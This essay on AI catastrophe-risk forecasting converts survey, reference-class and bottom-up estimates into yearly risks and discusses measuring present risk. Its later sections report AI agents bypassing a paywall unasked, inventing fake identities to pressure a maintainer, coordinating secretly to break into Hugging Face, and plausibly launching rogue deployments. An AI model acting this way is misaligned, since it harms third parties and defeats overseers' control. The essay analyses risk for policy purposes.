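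These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to show the difference between them. If both answered the same thousand questions about events with true probabilities spread between 0 and 1 percent, about 5 of the events would happen where the second forecaster expected 10, which would usually be enough to expose the exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that skill doesn't carry over from one kind of question to another. There aren't a thousand events like extinction by AI on which to test a forecaster, and an excellent record on elections wouldn't persuade anyone that a forecaster was right about an imminent alien landing.

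Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials learn much from the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would set the threshold for optimism about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

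Narayanan and Kapoor are more willing to accept forecasts of capabilities and economic effects, because a forecaster can build up a record. A date for a well-defined milestone therefore meets their standard more easily than a yearly risk of extinction does. The milestone also has to matter. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined a match by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

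Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also help if it is high. This is a fair objection, and their essay does not answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, which is a fairly confident claim about something they say nobody can estimate.

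A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Mowshowitz makes this point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a reply to a physicist who had attacked AI 2027's model. He argues that since nobody can put off these decisions, people should share their probabilities and their reasons. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to the same critic, argues that extreme uncertainty should lead people to give AGI a real chance of arriving within their lifetimes. The critic had criticized the few people who overreact to AI, even though far more people do virtually nothing.

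We can sometimes work out the risk estimate implied by a decision. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and the government values the damage at $100 trillion. The measure pays for itself if the risk is above 0.02 percent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that, even if no one there has ever named a figure.

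Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of arithmetic and compare it to Pascal's wager, because with large enough stakes a tiny invented probability can justify almost anything. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a sensible reason not to halt AI development on a guess. It is less convincing as a reason to reject a cheap measure, where the government only has to judge whether the risk is above 0.02 percent. Forecasters who put the risk at 0.3 percent and at 3 percent would both approve the measure.

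## Published estimates of AI risk, put on a yearly footing

Most surveys about AI catastrophe ask how likely it is by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Anyone who wants a yearly figure to compare with the cost of a safeguard, or with Hellman's 1 percent for nuclear war, usually has to calculate it. The arithmetic is easy, but the choice of event, the averaging method and the assumed spread of the risk over the years can each change the answer by a factor of about twenty or more.

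### Yearly figures from the 2026 expert panel

The most useful recent survey is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and also surveys superforecasters and the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years.

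The experts answered separately for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the cumulative risk by the end of each period, and the annual risk it implies.

| Period | Slow progress, cumulative | Slow progress, per year | Rapid progress, cumulative | Rapid progress, per year |
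|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid 2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 0.018% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1% | 0.046% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 2% | 0.020% | 10% | 0.11% |

The institute published only the cumulative figures. The yearly ones are conversions that take "by 2030" to mean by the end of that year and assume a constant hazard within each period. For a period of n years,

annual risk = 1 − (S_end / S_start)^(1/n)

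Under rapid progress, the chance that no such catastrophe has happened falls from 99 percent at the end of 2030 to 95 percent at the end of 2050. Dividing 0.95 by 0.99 and taking the twentieth root gives 0.9979, so the annual risk is about 0.21 percent.

The institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That ratio is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would be large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

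These yearly figures come from medians at different dates, and the person in the middle for 2030 may not be in the middle for 2050. In a panel of three, for example, one member might put the cumulative risk at 5 percent by both dates, another at 1 percent by both, and the third at zero by 2030 and 10 percent by 2050. The medians would be 1 and 5 percent, the same as the real panel's under rapid progress. They seem to show a risk of about 4 percent between the two dates, but two of the three people expect no risk in that period. The institute could solve this problem by calculating each expert's yearly risk before taking the median. It did something similar when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk separately for each expert. The median share was 67 percent under rapid progress and about 30 percent under slow progress.

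A constant hazard is also a doubtful assumption, especially before 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI might become as capable as the best humans only near the end of the decade, so most of the 1 percent risk could come in 2030.

A single figure also requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert on its panel predicted in 2025 that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. This is a forecast of how the panel will vote, and the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out that it had presented the figure as an ordinary probability. Treating it as a probability anyway, and giving every other future the slow scenario's risk, yields a cumulative risk by 2050 of about 1.9 percent, or 0.08 percent a year. That is probably too low, since some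 of those other futures would have moderate progress. The 23 percent may also be out of date. Kokotajlo now thinks it more likely than not that AIs will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, which would satisfy the cognitive half of the rapid scenario.

### A tenth of humanity or a hundred billion dollars

The same panel gave a far higher probability to a smaller disaster. Its median expert put the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 at 62 percent. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The experts' figure works out at 3.9 percent a year, almost twenty times the annual risk of the larger catastrophe under rapid progress. (Dividing 62 by the 24.5 years gives only 2.5 percent. That shortcut works for small probabilities but fails for large ones.)

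The institute also asked experts when the smaller disaster would happen, if it happened at all. They gave a 25 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62 percent chance that it happens gives a yearly risk of about 3 percent until the end of 2031, 5 percent for the next four years and 4 percent after that, so spreading the risk evenly over the years is not far wrong here.

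The definition matters even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

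If organizations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by September 2030 at 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Those are annual risks of about 4.7 and 4.6 percent. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both five-year figures fall to 12 percent, or 2.5 percent a year.

"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Even the new threshold may not be very far off. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, assuming rapid AI progress,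 saw a one-in-four chance that the total for 2031 would be $93 billion or more. An expert thinking of fraud could reasonably give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

The Axios article *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". It left out the financial losses included in the original definition.

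The 24 risks also can't be added up, because they overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely in that time. If every catastrophe on the list were the same one, the total would be only 21.5 percent, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that they never asked the experts for the total.

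Most of the twentyfold gap between the Delphi experts' 4.7 percent a year and the 2026 panel's 0.22 percent comes from asking about different events. The panel's answers also imply a 15.5 percent chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2031, which is not far below the Delphi experts' 21.5 percent for one category of risk by September 2030. The Delphi experts are still more pessimistic, because their figure leaves out the other 23 categories.

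Selection may explain some of what remains. Some of the Delphi experts volunteered through a public form, and all rated risks in their own fields, which they may worry about more than other people do.

### Six forecasters and three averages

In 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety published estimates for an event that falls between these two. It asked its members how likely AI was to cause more than a million deaths in any one year of the next ten. The six who answered gave 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent.

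The group combined these six forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds. It converted each probability to odds (10 percent becomes 1 to 9), multiplied the six odds together, took the sixth root and converted the result back to a probability, which gave 9.7 percent, or 1.0 percent a year. The median is 13 percent, or 1.4 percent a year, and the ordinary average is 17.3 percent, or 1.9 percent a year. Each is a defensible summary, but none shows the range of the forecasts, which runs from about 0.1 percent a year to 5 percent a year. One member admitted to wavering between 0.2 and 20 percent.

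Some of this disagreement was about the question. One forecaster gave a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70 percent chance of a million deaths if it arrived, and a 20 percent chance if it didn't. That makes 40 percent in total:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This forecaster counted wars fought with AI, but the group said in a comment that it was unsure whether wars caused by AI should count. Samotsvety counted an event in every category it fitted, so its 10 percent estimate for AI overlaps with its 23 percent estimate for war.

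The Delphi study reports means, and the 2026 panel reports medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean a lot but barely move a median, so part of the difference between the two surveys' results may also come from this choice of average.

### What happened to the megafauna

One can also look for past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and count how often they ended badly, instead of asking people for their opinions. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of such reference classes. They include the fate of other species after a more intelligent one appeared, known threats to humanity such as asteroids, earlier inventions that seemed dangerous, and the rate of product recalls.

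The arithmetic mean of these classes gives a 3.75 percent chance of human extinction in the first fifty years of superhuman AI, or 0.076 percent a year. The geometric mean is 0.032 percent over fifty years, or 0.0006 percent a year. The choice of mean therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than a hundred, compared with less than two for Samotsvety's forecasters. Among these classes, known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism average 0.005 percent over fifty years, while earlier inventions average 3.9 percent. Since no invention has wiped out humanity, the figure for inventions depends heavily on the probability assumed before looking at the record, as Laplace's rule does.

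The choice of which members to include in a class can matter as much. About half of all megafauna species (the largest animals, such as mammoths) went extinct after humans arrived, so the estimate for AI is 50 percent if humans are the only comparable newcomer. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes, which are also intelligent. Counting all eight great ape species lowers the estimate to 6.25 percent, and counting all of the roughly 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11 percent.

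Narayanan and Kapoor think such comparisons teach us nothing about AI, while Freitas-Groff offers them as a starting point that people should adjust. They at least show what someone has to believe to reach a given number. A high estimate requires the comparison with humans and other animals, or with past inventions, and a very low one requires treating AI like an asteroid. The comparisons also give much higher figures for AI taking over resources than for AI killing everyone. The average expected share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control is 16 to 26 percent.

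### Multiplying attackers, attempts and damage

A bottom-up estimate breaks the path to harm into parts, estimates each part and multiplies them. Engineers have long assessed nuclear power stations this way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. With made-up figures of ten attackers, 200 attempts each, a 6.4 percent success rate and $0.8 million of damage, the calculation is:

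10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The success rate is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps in turn, such as breaking into a network and then running malicious code. If each of five steps worked 58 percent of the time, about 6.6 percent of attacks would succeed. AI that raised the success rate of each step to 70 percent would increase the overall rate to 17 percent. AI could also bring in more attackers, let each one try more often and help them choose richer victims. If it doubled all four factors in the example, the damage would rise sixteenfold, to $1.6 billion a year.

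To estimate AI's effect, the researchers began with figures for attackers who make little or no use of it. For one of the nine risk models, cybersecurity experts then estimated a range for how much each factor would change if an AI could solve test problems of a given difficulty. For the other eight, the team experimented with language models playing the part of experts. These tended to predict smaller increases in the number of attacks and the damage than people did, and were more confident in their predictions. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage. The AI of late 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine risk models. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

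A bottom-up model is easy to challenge because a critic who thinks one of the numbers is too high can change it and recalculate. Multiplying the four factors can still leave out a great deal, including how they affect one another. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will probably try them, and companies will spend more on defense. The result is also an average loss, which doesn't show the chance of a catastrophe. At $0.8 million each, it would take 125,000 successful attacks to cause $100 billion in damage, and the example produces 128. A catastrophe of that size would more likely come from one attack that disabled thousands of companies at once.

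*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) uses a similar model that does produce a yearly probability. Righetti puts the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year. He estimates that it would rise to 1.0 percent if future AI systems passed two thresholds for helping such people and nobody added safeguards. His 90 percent range for that higher figure is 0.15 to 13 percent. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates of the two probabilities, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. Only the increase from the first probability to the second is a risk from AI, because the first would remain without it.

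Some forecasters have given annual risks directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts was a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

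In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters about a similar event in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3 percent, not the 1.5 percent that the earlier conditional forecast might have suggested now that its condition had been met. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a two-hundredfold range. The forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of the novices who could use language models from mid 2025, 5.2 percent completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The forecasters' median estimate fell to 0.2 percent. A conditional forecast can therefore be a poor guide even after its condition is met, because people may find that the condition meant less than they had assumed.

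The uncertainty is too wide to justify a figure as precise as 0.21 percent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends that assessors choose a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, when there is little or no history to draw on. The 2026 panel's estimate of yearly risk until 2050 would then be 0.1 to 1 percent under rapid progress and 0.01 to 0.1 percent under slow progress.

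### The disagreement over the next few years

In an older survey, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Participants debated in teams and were rewarded for persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. The median AI expert gave 0.35 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.01, 0.73 and 2.13 percent for the same dates.

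In the table below, "given" marks a figure that was already yearly in the source, and "converted" marks one calculated by spreading a longer forecast evenly over its period.

| Source and date of forecast | Respondents or method | Event | Horizon | Condition | Original figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid 2026 | AI experts, median | AI kills over 10% of people | To 2030 | Slow progress | 0.08% | 0.018% (converted) |
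| Forecasting Research Institute, mid 2026 | AI experts, median | AI kills over 10% of people | To 2030 | Rapid progress | 1% | 0.22% (converted) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid 2026 | AI experts, median | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | None | 62% | 3.9% (converted) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Experts on this risk, mean | Dangerous capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | To September 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% | 4.7% (converted) |
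| Samotsvety, 2024 | Six forecasters, geometric mean of odds | AI causes over a million deaths in one year | Ten years | None | 9.7% | 1.0% (converted) |
| Freitas-Groff, undated | Reference classes, geometric and arithmetic means | Human extinction | Fifty years | Superhuman AI exists | 0.032% and 3.75% | 0.0006% and 0.076% (converted) |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts, median | AI kills over 10% of people | To 2030 | None | 0.35% | 0.043% (converted) |
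| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters, median | AI kills over 10% of people | To 2030 | None | 0.01% | 0.0012% (converted) |
| Righetti, 2025 | Bottom-up model | Lone attacker starts an epidemic | One year | AI passes two thresholds, no new safeguards | 1.0% | 1.0% (given) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Biology and biosecurity experts, median | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | None | 0.3% | 0.3% (given) |
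| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Experts and superforecasters, median | People cause an outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | None | 0.2% | 0.2% (given) |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of up to several thousand. Even the four rows that describe the same event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, differ by a factor of about 180 for the years to 2030. Part of this gap exists because the 2022 forecasts cover a longer period, including four years that have now passed. If all of the superforecasters' risk lay in the years still to come, the gap would still be about a hundredfold.

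For 2031 to 2050, the same four forecasts are much closer together. The annual risk is 0.036 percent for the 2022 superforecasters, 0.046 percent for the 2026 experts if progress is slow, 0.21 percent for the same experts if it is rapid, and 0.24 percent for the 2022 experts. The highest is less than seven times the lowest. Forecasters therefore disagree most about the risk in the next few years, which is the current rate that some people want to present first.

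This also shows that spreading a long-range estimate evenly over the years can badly misstate the near-term risk. The superforecasters' 2.13 percent by 2100 becomes 0.027 percent a year, about twenty times the rate they gave for the years to 2030.

Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about timing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent. Progress on AI benchmarks has since been faster than participants expected.

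A follow-up survey asked some of the participants about human extinction. Experts put the unconditional risk by 2100 at 2 percent, nine times the superforecasters' 0.225 percent. If AGI arrived by 2070, the figures were 6 and 1 percent. Extending the horizon to 2200 raised them to 7 and 3 percent, which narrowed the gap to little more than a factor of two. Only 23 experts answered, and the follow-up defined extinction more loosely than the tournament had. Still, the two groups were much closer on whether AGI would eventually kill everyone than on how soon.

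## Nowcasting: can present risk be measured?

Some forecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about the risk before 2030, though they are all looking at the same AI systems. Better measurements of those systems ought to bring their estimates closer together. Economists have a milder version of this problem every quarter, because nobody knows how fast the economy is growing until well after the fact, and they use nowcasting to deal with it.

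### One quarter of GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of US GDP growth about a month after each quarter ends. Monthly figures for retail sales, housing starts and trade come out sooner, on different days. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) describes a model that uses such figures to estimate growth before BEA does. The model uses "bridge equations" to relate each monthly series to the quarterly component it feeds into, and fills in missing months with statistical forecasts. The bank updates the estimate six or seven times a month. It makes no adjustments by judgment and doesn't change the code until BEA has published its first estimate for the quarter.

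GDPNow tracks several measures, including final sales to private domestic purchasers, which adds consumer spending to private fixed investment and is a good guide to underlying demand. Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) reports that on October 28, the nowcast for this measure's annual growth rate in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.7 percent. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published the next day, put it at 4.9 percent. Four weeks later, BEA raised its figure to 5.8 percent, according to Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026). The nowcast missed the first official estimate by 0.2 points and the second by 1.1, so anyone who grades it has to decide which official figure to use.

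The nowcast for total GDP in the current quarter has been much more volatile. It fell from 2.9 to 1.9 percent on November 27, when early indicators more than doubled the model's estimate of import growth. It was back up to 3.1 percent by December 1 and down to 1.8 percent on December 4, after the monthly jobs report, according to the Atlanta Fed's log.

People can use such a jumpy number because they know how large its errors usually are. The Atlanta Fed calculates that from 2011 to 2022, the final nowcast for each quarter missed BEA's first estimate by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Some errors are much larger. Higgins and McTier (2022) describe a quarter in which the model estimated growth of 0.4 percent the day before BEA reported a contraction of 1.4 percent.

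### What AI risk lacks

GDP is by definition the sum of its components, so a better figure for imports gives a better figure for GDP. No such sum connects an AI's test scores to the chance that it causes a disaster. There will also never be an official figure for the risk in 2026, because people will find out only whether a catastrophe happened.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit on monthly risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk over a set period ahead, and the government would take a weighted average. The group admits that the estimates would be subjective, that companies would press the assessors to call their AIs safe, and that nobody could grade the estimates afterwards, since a single failure could be irreversible.

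Assessors could at least break the path to a catastrophe into steps and measure as many of them as possible. To escape its developers' control, an AI needs the ability and an opportunity. The safeguards then have to fail, and the damage has to become catastrophic before anyone stops it. Assessors have less evidence about each successive step.

### Capability at Anthropic

Capability is the easiest step to measure. The most thorough recent attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving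 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

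Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the information could speed up other developers. By contrast, anyone can download GDPNow's data and past forecasts.

Even if the factor of two is exactly right, it only measures speed. If most of the danger from AI comes with each new advance, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, but that could mean a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 percent or from 1 to 2 percent. Forecasters can use METR's result to adjust an estimate of the risk, but they have to get that estimate from another source.

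Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capability is also becoming harder to measure as AIs improve. At Anthropic, this is partly because benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for measuring the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an internal survey in arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later tests had shown that the model couldn't do such research in key fields and nobody had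 publicly reported it doing so.

### Opportunities and failed safeguards

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best source on whether AI agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without anyone having approved it or knowing about it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR considered the agents' abilities, their possible motives and the safeguards in their way. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

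METR didn't turn "plausibly" into a probability, and a small rogue deployment falls far short of a catastrophe. The report covers only one month, which ended almost nine months ago. GDPNow, by comparison, has had around fifty updates since then. METR hopes to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but the companies take part voluntarily. In the first round, any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

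Some safeguard failures become public. Anthropic says that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports both cases, along with a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

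A much larger failure happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

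Turning this count of nineteen cases into a rate would require knowing how much the agents had worked and how many failures nobody noticed or disclosed. Most of OpenAI's cases date from May or June. Its agents may have behaved worse in those months, or the company may have examined them more closely.

### Five quiet years

At the last step, the record is empty, because no AI has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that the surveys ask about. How reassuring is that? Suppose the annual risk is p in every year, and the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

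(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well when n is large. It takes about 300 years without an event to bring the upper bound down to 1 percent. Hellman starts counting for nuclear war in 1955, and the 71 years since then give an upper bound of about 4 percent, four times his estimate.

For five quiet years, the approximation gives an upper bound of 60 percent on the annual risk, and the exact formula gives 45 percent. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but the quiet years alone can't rule it out, because a 45 percent annual risk would still produce five quiet years in a row one time in twenty. A 1 percent risk would produce them 95 percent of the time, and a 0.1 percent risk 99.5 percent of the time. Someone who began by thinking the 1 percent and 0.1 percent risks equally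 likely should now give the lower one a probability of 51 percent.

Counting in months makes no difference. Sixty quiet months put the upper bound at 4.9 percent a month, which again comes to 45 percent a year. Counting every time somebody uses an AI doesn't help either. Suppose a company has run a million agents without a disaster. The upper bound is 3 in a million per agent, so if the company runs another million next year, the upper bound for that year is 95 percent. This also assumes that the agents are independent, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses and can work together, as they did at Hugging Face.

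The five years would also have to be alike. Lifland estimates that the best AI's time horizon on coding tasks grew about sevenfold in one year, so an uneventful 2022 is very weak evidence about the danger in 2027. If only the past year's models are comparable to next year's, n is 1 and the upper bound is 95 percent.

None of this means the risk is above 1 percent. Most of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel evidently think it is well below that. But they need some other reason to think so, such as evidence that today's models can't do what a catastrophe would require.

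### What near misses can add

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so people can count them. If there are m near misses a year and each has a chance c of turning into a catastrophe, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − c)ᵐ, or roughly m × c when that product is small.

Suppose an agency records 20 serious failures of AI safeguards in a year. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate is probably between 12 and 31 a year, which is precise enough for most purposes. It is harder to estimate c, the probability that a failure leads to catastrophe. If c is one in 10,000, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.2 percent. If c is one in 100, the risk is 18 percent. Both values are consistent with the record, because 20 failures without a catastrophe only put an upper bound of 14 percent on c.

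Using near misses to estimate the risk of catastrophe requires assuming that both have the same causes. This was true of the Concorde, and engineers could see how a burst tire might lead to a crash. Nobody has a similar account of how an AI would go from getting around a paywall to seizing a datacenter. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because agents that coordinate in secret and break into other computers are doing some of what a rogue deployment would need to do.

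The value of c must also stay constant, but with AI it could rise or fall. Developers fix the weaknesses that each incident exposes, while stronger models can do more damage with the weaknesses that remain.

Assumptions about the remaining safeguards matter just as much. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same flaw causes every failure. A near miss that the last safeguard stopped is therefore poor evidence that this safeguard usually works.

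A count of AI incidents is only useful if people report them consistently. A fixed definition and compulsory reporting would solve much of that problem and at least show whether failures were becoming more common.

### Observed or expected

AI keeps improving while evaluators measure it, so a company that waits for proof that it has crossed a danger threshold will get that proof some time after crossing it. At double the old pace, the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic brought as much progress as 22 weeks used to.

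Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

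On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so the announcement was partly a forecast. The economist Jason Abaluck's proposal for regulation triggered by forecasts relies on the same idea. Acting on an expectation gives a company time to prepare, but outsiders are even less able to check an expectation than a measurement.

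Crossing the early-warning threshold doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

In October, Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. However, The News International reported that by late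 November DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both companies may be right about their own progress, but each uses its own index, so part of the difference could come from how they measure it. GDPNow's users don't have this problem because a single agency defines GDP.

### Good forecasters and rare events

Where measurement fails, one could ask skilled forecasters. Some have excellent records on questions that resolve within a few months, and AI has nearly caught up with them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places in the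 summer 2026 individual ranking.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, in which several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. The institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy betting markets. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

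If Good Judgment is right about the copying, it will be harder to get a reliable catastrophe rate from a bot. Prices for interest-rate decisions are informative because traders who misjudge the decisions lose money within weeks. Traders who bet against human extinction don't face that risk, because if they were wrong, nobody would be alive to pay or be paid.

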